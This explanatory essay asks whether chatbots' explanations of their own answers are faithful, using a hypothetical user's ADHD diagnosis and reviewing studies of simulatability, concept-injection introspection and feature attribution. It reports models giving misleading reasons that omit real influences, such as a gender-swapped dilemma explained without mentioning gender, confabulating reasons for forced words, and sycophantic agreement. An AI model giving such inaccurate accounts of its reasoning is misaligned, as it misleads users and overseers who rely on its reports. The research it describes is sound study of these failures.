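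A further obstacle is that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models show users only a summary of their reasoning, though the full text is available from many models whose weights are public. If Hannah opens the reasoning panel and finds no mention of the March note, she can't tell whether the model didn't use the note, used it without writing about it, or wrote about it in a passage the summary left out.

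### Using the reasons to predict the model

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from the prediction test of Mayne and colleagues. In a typical trial, a model reads a short profile of a patient, answers yes or no to whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the profile and the answer along with the profile of a similar patient. It predicts what the first model will answer for the similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it. The researchers then ask the first model about the similar patient and check both predictions. They call their measure the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

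NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

Suppose the predictor is right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 80 percent of the time with them. The gain is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 and the largest possible gain is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, so the NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 0.33. The explanations removed a third of the predictor's errors. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative value means they made the predictions worse. We divide by the largest possible gain because a predictor that already does well has little room to improve.

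The researchers tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases, with 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Except for the moral dilemmas, which the researchers prepared separately, both cases in a pair were real entries from the dataset and differed in at most two features. Five different models served as predictors.

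Every model's explanations improved the predictions. The NSG ranged from 11 to about 37 percent, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy before normalization. The result also held when the predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user. Larger Qwen 3 models explained themselves better than smaller ones, but there was no clear trend with size among commercial models. Letting models reason for longer helped only a little.

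Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations help a predictor just because they contain sensible remarks about heart disease, which any competent model could have written. They replaced the model's own explanations with those of other models that had given the same answers. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which counts against the unqualified claim in Sarkar's title.

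It counts less clearly against Sarkar's argument. The same weights produce a model's answers and its explanations, so both may show the same tendencies even if the model has no access to the earlier computation. A model that relies heavily on age when it judges heart patients may also tend to mention age when it writes about them. Its explanations would then predict its behaviour better than a stranger's would, even without access to how it reached a particular answer. Such explanations could still help Hannah learn how the chatbot tends to treat people like her, but they would be less useful for finding out what happened that evening.

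### When the reasons mislead

Some explanations made predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer, which happened in roughly 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 15.1 percent for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

In one of the moral dilemmas, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the genders, so that going straight would kill the women. Anyone relying on the explanation, which never mentioned gender, would have predicted that the model would go straight again, but it chose to swerve into the men.

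Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be due to chance. But Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The data offer little evidence that models mostly mislead to hide prejudice. For each feature, Mayne and colleagues compared how often explanations were highly misleading when the two cases differed in that feature and when they didn't. On the income questions, highly misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely when the cases differed in education and about 1.25 times as likely when they differed in occupation. Sex, race and age made no difference. The models apparently had the most trouble describing how they used the features that mattered most to the task. If this carries over to Hannah's case, her chatbot's reasons could be least dependable about the symptoms.

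### Objections to the tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that current tests can establish whether self-explanations are faithful. They argue that language models violate the assumptions behind many of these tests, which change the input and observe the output.

A language model can give different answers to identical input, and its explanations also vary from run to run, so it may reason differently even when it gives the same answer. A test that runs each question only once may count this variation as unfaithfulness, or miss real unfaithfulness because of it.

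Removing a comma can change a model's output, so researchers are sometimes wrong to assume that inputs which look similar to people are similar for the model. If deleting the March note from Hannah's input changes the diagnosis, the note's content may have mattered, or the model may have reacted to the new spacing. Asking for an explanation also changes the prompt, which can affect the answer that the model is supposed to explain.

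A further assumption is that parts of the input contribute to the answer separately, so deleting an important part should change the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model may fall back on general knowledge when the relevant words are missing. For example, models may still label a text positive or negative after someone removes every word that expresses a feeling. Inputs that researchers edit or write with another model can also look unnatural, which may cause the model to refuse or to respond to patterns that don't occur in real text.

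Some of these objections apply more strongly than others to the work of Mayne and colleagues. They used real dataset entries, which largely avoids the problem of unnatural inputs, and their main result held when the prompts were reworded. The objection about randomness is stronger, since they took only one answer per input, but random variation probably matters less for an average over 7,000 pairs than for a single striking case such as the one with the car.

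Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that researchers should also judge self-explanations by their actionability, or how well they help people make informed decisions and take concrete steps. They call actionability a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it, and write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon." But they also consider the faithfulness of self-explanations questionable and hard to measure, so there seem to be few that people could safely act on.

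They propose treating a self-explanation as an argument rather than as a report on the model. A medical system could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor, who can assess the evidence without knowing how the system works. Several models could argue for different views of the same case. A model could also translate the results of a more faithful technical method into plain language, if something checks the translation for invented causes.

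Sarkar similarly recommends that a chatbot asked for its reasons first state that it can't explain its own behaviour, and then offer arguments for and against its earlier answer. Hannah would get a list of points in favour of ADHD, points in favour of burnout, and what a doctor would want to know. The chatbot would answer her question about evidence and tell her that it can't answer her question about cause. People reading such a list may still confuse the two, since a fluent argument can make a wrong answer look right.

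### Training models to give better reasons

Developers could also try to make self-explanations more faithful, but nobody has a collection of faithful explanations to train on, because whether an explanation is faithful depends on the particular model.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built approximate explanations of a model's answers. For a sentence such as "I hate waking up early", which the model labels as negative, they blacked out one word at a time and recorded how far the probability of the model's answer fell. They used the word with the largest drop, here "hate", as the explanation to train on. They trained two versions of the language model Tulu-2 on explanations in three styles, which named the most important word, blacked it out, or replaced it to reverse the answer. To score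 the results, they made the edit that each explanation implied and counted how often the model's answer changed.

Training raised the larger version's score on labelling short texts as positive or negative from 14 to 26 percent for naming the word, from 11 to 20 percent for blacking it out, and from 30 to 60 percent for replacing it. Training in one style also improved the others, which suggests that the models learned more than a format. In a few settings the scores fell. They also remained low, perhaps because many answers don't depend on any single word. Even the explanations that the researchers had constructed for this task changed the answer in only 30 to 44 percent of cases. Tulu-2 is small and old by current standards, and one-word reasons are very different from what a chatbot writes about a person.

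Cheah and colleagues used free-form explanations and rewarded disclosure directly. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model explains this as helpfulness. If the word "secretly" is inserted, the model might decide that Jordan wants to take the credit. They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation when it had changed the answer, and for leaving it out when it had not. The model therefore couldn't reliably earn the reward by mentioning everything or nothing.

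The researchers measured the correlation between influence and mention, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. In two models with about 8 billion weights each, training raised the correlation from near zero to as high as 0.664, and to 0.691 on questions the models had not trained on. These results compare well with Anthropic's attempt to improve faithfulness indirectly through harder problems, although the two experiments used different models and measures.

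Cheah and colleagues also trained models to predict whether an insertion would change their own answer, without rewarding them for mentioning it. The models became good at this, with a correlation above 0.66 between predicted and actual outcomes, but their explanations still failed to mention the influential insertions. So a model may be able to identify what influenced its answer and still leave it out of its explanation, unless training rewards mentioning it.

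The improvement did not carry over well to other kinds of influence. Some models trained on random words and others on phrases that conveyed the user's bias. After training on random words, one model also disclosed biasing phrases to some extent, but the other did not. Neither model disclosed random words after training on biasing phrases. The researchers can't yet explain the difference. So a company that trained its chatbot to admit the influence of inserted words could not assume that it would also admit the influence of a note from memory.

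### Naming the change that would reverse the answer

Hannah could ask what would have changed the chatbot's answer instead of asking for its reasons. A reply such as "if your trouble with deadlines had started this year, I would have said burnout" is a counterfactual self-explanation. Its advantage is that someone can test it by making the change and checking whether the chatbot gives the predicted answer.

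*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested self-explanations from ten models in the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. Each model classified a text, for example a film review as positive or negative. It then edited the text as little as possible so that its own classification would change, and classified the edited text. The edit counted as faithful if the classification changed.

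Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the share of successful edits, after adjusting for task, model family and prompt. Larger models were also more likely to edit the passages that people had marked as relevant.

The way of asking mattered too. In 12 of 20 settings, models did best when they made the edit in the same conversation as the original classification, as they would if Hannah asked right away. Telling models to identify their key reasons before editing made the edits smaller and more consistent with human judgment, so the explanations looked better. But the edits changed the classification less often, so the explanations were less accurate about how the model classified.

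A successful edit doesn't prove that a model knows much about itself. A model needs only general knowledge of film reviews to turn a gloomy one into an enthusiastic one, and almost any model will classify the result as positive. A model would show self-knowledge by finding the smallest edit that changes its own answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, by Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, therefore tests whether edits are minimal as well as whether they work. It reports that models typically produce edits that work but don't know where their own answers would change. Models that reason before making such an edit don't try to predict how they would respond to it, and telling them to do so barely helps. This is perhaps unsurprising, since developers train models to predict text and solve problems, but hardly ever to predict their own decisions.

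Kalyvas and colleagues found that edits stayed fairly close to the original text, but they don't claim these were the smallest edits that would have worked. Both sets of results are therefore compatible with models getting the direction of an edit roughly right but not its size. Both also come from tasks with a few fixed labels. Hannah's chatbot could have named dozens of conditions or none, so it is much harder to find the point at which its answer would change.

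### The reasons for Hannah's diagnosis

Suppose the chatbot answers Hannah by citing her missed deadlines, lost time and unfinished projects. She can check these reasons against her own life, and they might be quite a good argument for an assessment.

The reasons Hannah's chatbot gave are weak evidence of what caused the diagnosis. The results of Mayne and colleagues suggest that such reasons would help someone guess more accurately how the chatbot would respond to a person who never missed a deadline. But their study used short profiles with two possible answers, while Hannah's chatbot had a year of conversations to draw on.

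She can infer almost nothing from the March note's absence from the reply, since models often leave out things that influenced them. A mention would be more informative, especially in reasoning the model wrote before the diagnosis, because the note would then have been part of the text that led up to it. Even so, a mention would not prove that the diagnosis depended on the note.

She should be careful about suggesting the note herself. If she asks "was it because I asked about my friend's medication?", a model that tends to agree with its users may well answer yes, even if the note made no difference. It is better to ask an open question about what would have changed the answer. If the chatbot replies that it would have said burnout without the note, someone with access to the notes can test that claim by deleting this one and running the conversation again.

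## Whether a model can observe its own workings

When Hannah asks why, her chatbot may be working only from the text of the conversation, in which case it is guessing at the cause, as anyone reading the conversation could. It may also be drawing on the internal activity that came just before it wrote "ADHD". Its reasons could then be testimony, because it would have access to something Hannah can't see. Researchers call it introspection when a model reports its internal states by accessing them rather than by guessing from the text.

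The self-knowledge advantage that Mayne and colleagues found doesn't show which of the two is happening. A stricter test requires the researcher to know what is happening inside the model before asking the model about it.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) ran such a test on Anthropic's models. He requires a model's report about itself to be accurate and grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different report. A chatbot's claim to be a "transformer-based language model" is accurate but not grounded, because the chatbot learned the phrase in training.

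A model also isn't observing its own workings if it worked out the answer by reading its own output. Anthropic once strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge inside a version of Claude, which then wrote about the bridge constantly. The model seemed to notice this only after it had mentioned the bridge repeatedly, and a human could have learned as much from the same text.

Lindsey's last requirement is that the model represents the fact that it is in a certain state. If a pattern for "love" makes a model complete "I am thinking about" with "love", the model may not have recognised anything before it produced the word. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet this requirement.

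### Planting a concept

Lindsey uses a method called concept injection, in which he plants a pattern in a model's internal activity and then asks the model about it. To find the pattern for "bread", he prompts the model with "Tell me about bread" and records the numbers in one layer just before the reply begins. He does the same for many other words, averages the results, and subtracts this average from the numbers for "bread". If a layer had only three numbers (real layers have thousands), and these were 3, 1 and 5 for "bread" and 2, 1 and 1 on average, the pattern for "bread" would be 1, 0 and 4.

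He then starts a new conversation in which his messages don't mention bread or anything related to it. He tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on some trials, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about. Software multiplies the pattern by a chosen strength and adds the result to the layer's numbers from just before the question until the end of the reply. In the example, a strength of 2 would add 2, 0 and 8.

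A trial counted as a success if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly, and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most successful of the nine Claude models Lindsey tested, succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the layer and injection strength that worked best. In 100 control trials without an injection, they never claimed to detect one.

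An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question, so Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The share of yes answers didn't rise. He also considered that the model might claim to detect a thought so that it could write about the injected concept, such as bread. When he told it that it could write about any concept if it detected nothing, the success rate was still 18 percent.

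Most trials failed. In one, with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the concept dominated the reply, and the model wrote about specks of dust as if they were in front of it. The successful replies contained details that Lindsey couldn't verify, such as a description of constellations "appearing vividly" in the model's processing. He treats only the detection and the name of the concept as established, and suspects the model may have invented the rest.

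Telling the model what to look for made a large difference. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested it had recognised the planted concept. Nobody tells Hannah's chatbot what to look for before she asks why it said what it did.

### Explaining a word it did not choose

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles Hannah's question more closely. He showed a model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. But if he had planted the pattern for "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended. Planting the pattern after the forced reply had no similar effect.

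This suggests that some models use their earlier activity, not just the text, when they judge a past answer. But when a model accepted the word "bread", it also made up an explanation for having said it. The actual causes were Lindsey's injection and the reply he had forced. So the model had some access to whether the word fitted its earlier activity, but that access did not let it explain correctly where the word came from.

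### Detecting a disturbance without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large models whose weights are public. Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9 percent of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent, and the two peaks came at different layers. Llama 3.1 405B detected up to 31.7 percent and named the right concept in at most 12.9 percent. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

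When the models guessed wrong, both tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things rather than things similar to the planted concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple". A model with even a vague impression of the concept would probably have made related errors, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that a model can detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is.

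They also changed how often the model named the concept correctly, with a smaller effect on detection. In the usual set-up, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok". They replaced this with the name of the planted concept, which in Qwen raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. When they stopped the injection before the reply began, correct naming dropped sharply. Much of the correct naming may therefore come from the injection pushing the concept into the reply, which doesn't require the model to recognize the concept.

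The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems, because Qwen had only 30 control trials. A model that gives false alarms 9 percent of the time would still have about a 6 percent chance of giving none in 30 trials. Injected patterns also made Qwen agree to strange claims. At one setting, it said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected injections more often than it agreed to these claims at the same setting, so a tendency to say yes explains only part of the result. At many other layers, however, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

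*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study that Lindsey co-advised, traced the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model from Google. Internal features, which the researchers call gates, push the model towards its default answer, "no". Features in earlier layers respond to planted patterns and suppress the gates, which lets the model answer yes. Naming the concept relies on largely different mechanisms in later layers, which fits what Lederman and Mahowald found without examining a model's internals.

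Before Google trained Gemma to act as an assistant, the model claimed to detect an injection about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. The trained version gave no false alarms but detected only 10.8 percent of injections. Macar and colleagues suspected that training models to refuse requests also trains them to deny having internal states. When they removed the part of the activity associated with refusal, the detection rate rose to 63.8 percent. The share of trials in which the model also named the right concept rose from 4.6 to 24.1 percent, but false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 percent.

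If Hannah's chatbot replies that it has no access to its own workings, that reply also reflects its training and isn't good evidence about what access it has. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case. The researchers planted concepts in the earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model and asked about them later, much as Hannah asks about an earlier answer. The model denied the injections in its replies, although its internal activity contained clear signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. Adding accurate information about AI introspection to the prompt raised detection from 0.3 percent to between 39 and 40 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percent.

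The same experiment offers some evidence that models can identify the injected concept. The researchers injected one of nine concepts and measured how much information the concept they recovered from the model gave about which one it was. With the informative prompt, this rose from 0.62 to 1.05 bits. Perfectly identifying nine equally frequent concepts would give about 3.17 bits, so the model had partial information at best. Lederman and Mahowald object that injecting a concept makes the matching word more likely even without recognition, and that the experiment doesn't clearly separate the two.

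Other researchers have found no detection. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials on a model where Lederman and Mahowald had found some. The settings may partly explain the difference, since Lederman and Mahowald reported only injection strengths at which Llama's detection peaked at 25 percent or more. According to *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), language models do not report injected pain states.

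### Two conditions for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that passing a test shows introspection in a strong sense only if the test meets two conditions. It must require privileged access, so that the model can't find the answer in the input alone. It must also require second-order computation, in which the report comes from a representation of another internal state, such as "my answer was a guess".

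Singh and colleagues show how a test can fail the condition of privileged access. In an earlier experiment, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences about people's actions into two groups according to a model's internal activity. They gave the model some sentences with their group labels, and it predicted the labels of new ones well. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the words, before any layer had processed them, could do as well or better. In another version, the groups depended on whether the sentences described something unethical. When the researchers replaced these groups with arbitrary ones, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have achieved by always guessing the larger group. It could have succeeded in the original task by judging the actions described, without observing its own activity.

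Concept injection does require privileged access, because the text doesn't reveal the injected concept. But Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected, so a model could succeed by detecting any irregularity. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept, but injected nothing. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often classified these trials as injections. When the models could choose between an injection, a manipulation of the text, and neither, Llama chose injection too often and performed near chance, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened.

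Even a model that passed this test might not meet the condition of second-order computation. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of a model's activations exceeds a threshold. The rule could detect injections reliably without monitoring the activations in any meaningful sense. They also point out that everything a model does depends on its internal states. A model that labels a film review as negative uses its representation of the review's tone, but we wouldn't normally conclude that it introspects on that representation.

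To establish introspection in this sense, they want experiments in which ordinary processing and self-monitoring would lead to different reports, and evidence from inside the model of a separate monitoring process. They conclude that current evidence is insufficient to show that models have this ability, but they don't rule it out.

Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a standard that is easier to apply to Hannah's case in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. A process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about a model's internal states than an outsider could get with the same computation or less. When they had models reason about their own temperature setting, the answers could look introspective without meeting this standard. Likewise, if a second chatbot could read Hannah's conversation and explain the diagnosis equally well, her own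 chatbot's explanation would involve no special access.

In December 2026, a year after the first injection results, Shiller's *LLM Introspection* reproduced the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent self-knowledge, which generally weakens the case for introspection. The most plausible candidates for introspection are commercial models that outsiders can't inspect, so he thinks researchers inside the companies now have to show that their models differ from the open ones.

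### What the objections leave standing

The failure to distinguish injections from manipulated text doesn't rule out introspection. Singh and colleagues note that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. Similarly, Hannah could be right that a song is stuck in her head without knowing whether she heard it in a shop that morning.

Macar and colleagues argue that the mechanism they found does more than bias the model towards answering "yes". They took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and subtracted each concept's activity pattern from the other's, which produced two opposite patterns. If detection depended on a single direction in the activity, at most one of the two should have triggered it, but both did in 23.3 percent of pairs. Singh and colleagues cite this study as a first step towards the internal evidence they ask for, although it doesn't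 show that the model represents its own states.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) adds that the components that detect anomalies also help report signals arising within the model. This makes it less likely that the mechanism is useful only for detecting injections. But the result concerns models trained for the task, and the paper takes no position on whether models without such training have privileged access.

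Some evidence also comes from experiments that don't use concept injection. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a broad overview of the field, describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model learned to predict its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But Song and colleagues found that models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical tracked their own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. The overview describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

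The claim that some models' reports at least sometimes depend on their internal states has held up fairly well. *Introspection or entropy?*, a sceptical replication on open models, accepts that reports can be accurate and grounded in limited cases. The stronger claim that models have a general ability to inspect their own processing has little support so far.

### How well people explain themselves

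The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people also have little access to the processes behind their judgments and often invent explanations afterwards. Lederman and Mahowald see a resemblance to their own results, in which models detect something unusual and then make up what it was.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* discusses the choice-blindness experiments that Petter Johansson and colleagues published in 2005. Participants chose between photographs of faces, and the researchers secretly swapped the chosen one for another before asking for reasons. Many participants didn't notice and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Lindsey's model did much the same when it explained why it had said "bread". In both cases, the researchers could tell the explanation was wrong because they had an independent record of what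 had happened.

Such a record is often missing. In 1978, Smith and Miller objected that much of the evidence on human introspection compared one person's report with an effect measured across a group, a comparison that can't show what that person had access to. The same problem could arise with a chatbot. Suppose it names ADHD in 40 of 100 runs with the March note and in 20 of 100 without it. The note then affects the answer on average, but an explanation that omits it could still be right about the run Hannah saw.

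Some people conclude that AI is held to a double standard. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues worried in 2019 that people expect too much transparency from automated decisions, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. In *AI Is an Unreliable Narrator But so are You*, the blogger mvaleadvocate argues that people are terrible at explaining their own decisions, yet chatbots now hedge as if they had to prove every statement about themselves.

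This argument, like Cappelen and Dever's about neurons, works better for questions of evidence than for questions of cause. If people are unreliable about the causes of their own judgments, we have reason to check their reports, but no more reason to trust a chatbot's.

Researchers have been strict about checking people's reports about themselves. Singh and colleagues point out that much apparent self-knowledge in people rests on shallow cues. For example, people may judge how well they remember something by how familiar it feels, without examining the memory itself. When researchers claimed that some animals monitor their own uncertainty, critics offered simpler explanations, and progress required evidence from both behaviour and the brain. Asking for similar evidence about models therefore holds them to a similar standard. That standard may be easier to meet for models, since researchers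 with access to a model can record its entire computation, which nobody can do with a brain.

### From a planted concept to Hannah's diagnosis

In most of these experiments, a researcher plants a pattern that doesn't belong in the conversation and asks the model to look for it. The March note about Hannah's friend's medication may have changed the answer she received, but it was a normal part of the input and the model processed it normally. A mechanism that detects irregularities might therefore not have detected it.

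Even if the chatbot could report that ADHD medication was strongly represented in its activity just before the diagnosis, it would be reporting a state, and Hannah asked about a cause. Representations of lateness, stress and burnout may have been active too, and any of them could have been present without affecting the result. To report the cause, the model would have to know that it would have written "burnout" without the note. Concept injection doesn't test for such knowledge.

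An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues comes closer. As Lindsey describes it, they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes. The models could then report these weights accurately without seeing the choices they had made. With similar knowledge, Hannah's chatbot could perhaps tell her that it generally gives a lot of weight to losing track of time. But Singh and colleagues note that such reports may come from knowledge stored in training, not from observing a decision as the model makes it. Stored knowledge of general tendencies wouldn't show whether one note changed the answer Hannah got on one evening.

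## Testing an answer by changing the input

Hannah can learn something about why the chatbot gave her a diagnosis without trusting its reasons or looking inside the model. She changes one thing in the input, asks several times, and compares how often the diagnosis appears with and without the change. Each altered input is called a counterfactual. She has to ask several times because the same input can produce different answers.

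### Twenty runs with the history and twenty without

Suppose someone asks Hannah's question 20 times with her chat history available and 20 times without it, starting a new conversation each time. Suppose the diagnosis appears in 16 of the 20 runs with the history and in 5 of the 20 without it. These hypothetical rates are 80 and 25 percent, a difference of 55 percentage points.

Another 40 runs would probably give a somewhat different result. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a margin of error:

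margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, and the factor 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence. With rates of 0.80 and 0.25 and 20 runs each, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.0080 + 0.0094), or about 0.26. The estimated difference is therefore 55 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 29 to 81 points. The formula is rough for samples this small, but chance alone is a poor explanation for a gap that large. Four times as many runs would halve the margin.

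She would learn very little from one run with her history and one without it. If the diagnosis appeared in half of all runs whether or not the chatbot had her history, a quarter of such pairs would still show the diagnosis only in the run with the history.

Hannah can conclude from the 40 runs that her history made the diagnosis much more likely, at least for this model and this wording. She also learns that the chatbot sometimes gives the diagnosis when given only her question, so it might say the same to a stranger who asked it.

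She can't tell which part of the history mattered, because the test removed all of it at once. To test the March note, someone would have to delete only that note. She also can't be sure whether the history led to the answer she originally received, since up to 5 of the 16 diagnoses might have appeared without it. The test doesn't show whether she has ADHD.

### Tests that Hannah can run herself

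The easiest test for Hannah is to turn memory off. She should use the same words every time and decide beforehand which answers count as a diagnosis, since "you could ask a doctor about ADHD" is a borderline case. She should also alternate runs with memory on and off. If she did all the memory-on runs first and the company updated the model halfway through, she might mistake the effect of the update for the effect of her history.

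Repeating the test with memory on can also change the history being tested. After Hannah has asked ten times what is going on with her, the software may have stored a note that she worries about her mental health. Later runs would then use a different history from the one she wanted to test.

She can also ask a more neutral question, such as "What do you notice about how I plan my work?" If the diagnosis mostly disappears, her original wording contributed to it. Trying several neutral versions helps, because any one may differ from the original in ways she didn't intend.

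To test for sycophancy, she can tell the chatbot in some runs that she thinks she has ADHD, and in others that she thinks she is just exhausted. If it agrees with whatever she suggests, its answers are weak evidence about her.

Hannah can't change the company's hidden instructions or the model's weights. She may also be unable to remove an individual note if the memory summary doesn't list it. The company could run all of these tests on the exact text the model received that evening, if it kept a copy.

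### Dividing the effect among several causes

Even with full access, deleting notes one at a time can mislead. Suppose the memory contains one note about a deadline missed in May and another about one missed in June. The diagnosis appears in 80 percent of runs if at least one note is present and in 25 percent if both are missing. Deleting either note alone leaves the rate at 80 percent, so a tester who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the missed deadlines didn't matter.

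Feature attribution methods try to avoid this mistake by testing combinations of features. A feature is any part of the input, such as a word, a note or a number on a form. The method scores each feature's contribution to the output.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, creates many altered versions of an input, for example by deleting random words, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, in which each word present adds a fixed amount to the predicted output. Versions that resemble the original count for more in the fitting. If "deadline" adds 0.30 and "schedule" adds 0.02, the explanation is that "deadline" mattered far more. The formula approximates the model only for inputs close to this one. Each altered version also requires another run, and Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the computation required makes such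 methods hard to use on models with hundreds of billions of weights.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint gain fairly among the players who produced it. For a model, the players are the features. Imagine adding the features to an empty input one by one and noting how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of this change over all possible orders:

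φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features that doesn't include i. There are n features in total, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

In an invented example, let A be the notes about deadlines and B the wording of Hannah's question. The probability of the diagnosis is 0.10 with a neutral question and no notes, 0.30 with A alone, 0.50 with B alone and 0.80 with both. A adds 0.20 when it comes first (from 0.10 to 0.30) and 0.30 when it comes after B (from 0.50 to 0.80). The Shapley value of A is the average of these, 0.25. B adds 0.40 when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second, so its value is 0.45. The two values add up to 0.70, the difference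 between the probability with both (0.80) and with neither (0.10).

The method also handles the two deadline notes sensibly. Each gets half of the 55-point difference, instead of nothing.

Two features have four combinations, ten have 1,024, and thirty have more than a billion, so software estimates Shapley values from a sample of combinations. The best-known version is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017.

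### What attribution scores fail to predict

A feature's score can differ from the effect of changing that feature, although people often read a high score as a prediction that changing the feature would change the output. In the example, A has a Shapley value of 0.25, but removing A from the full input lowers the probability by 0.30.

The gap can be much wider. Suppose the probability of the diagnosis is 0.40 with neither feature, 0.20 with A alone, 0.50 with B alone and 0.70 with both. A lowers the probability by 0.20 when it is added first and raises it by 0.20 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is zero. Yet removing A from the full input would reduce the probability from 0.70 to 0.50.

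Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result that covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Integrated gradients adds up how sensitively the output responds to each feature along a straight path from the baseline to the actual input.

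The theorem limits how well a user can do with such methods. In the worst case, their specificity (the rate at which they correctly reject some behaviour of the model) can be no higher than 1 minus their sensitivity (the rate at which they correctly detect it). Someone who ignores the scores and flips a coin does equally well. The result applies to neural networks of moderate size and to any other class of models flexible enough to include simple functions made of straight pieces.

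Suppose a model's only input is the number of deadlines Hannah missed, its output for her is 0.8, and its average output on the baseline is 0.3. Completeness requires the input's score to be the difference, 0.5. Missing one more deadline might raise the output of one model with these figures and lower the output of another. Both models give the same score, so she can't tell from the score which kind she is dealing with.

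The theorem assumes features that can take many values, such as an income or a credit score. It doesn't directly cover a note that is either present or absent, but the example with the Shapley value of zero shows that a similar problem can arise for such a note.

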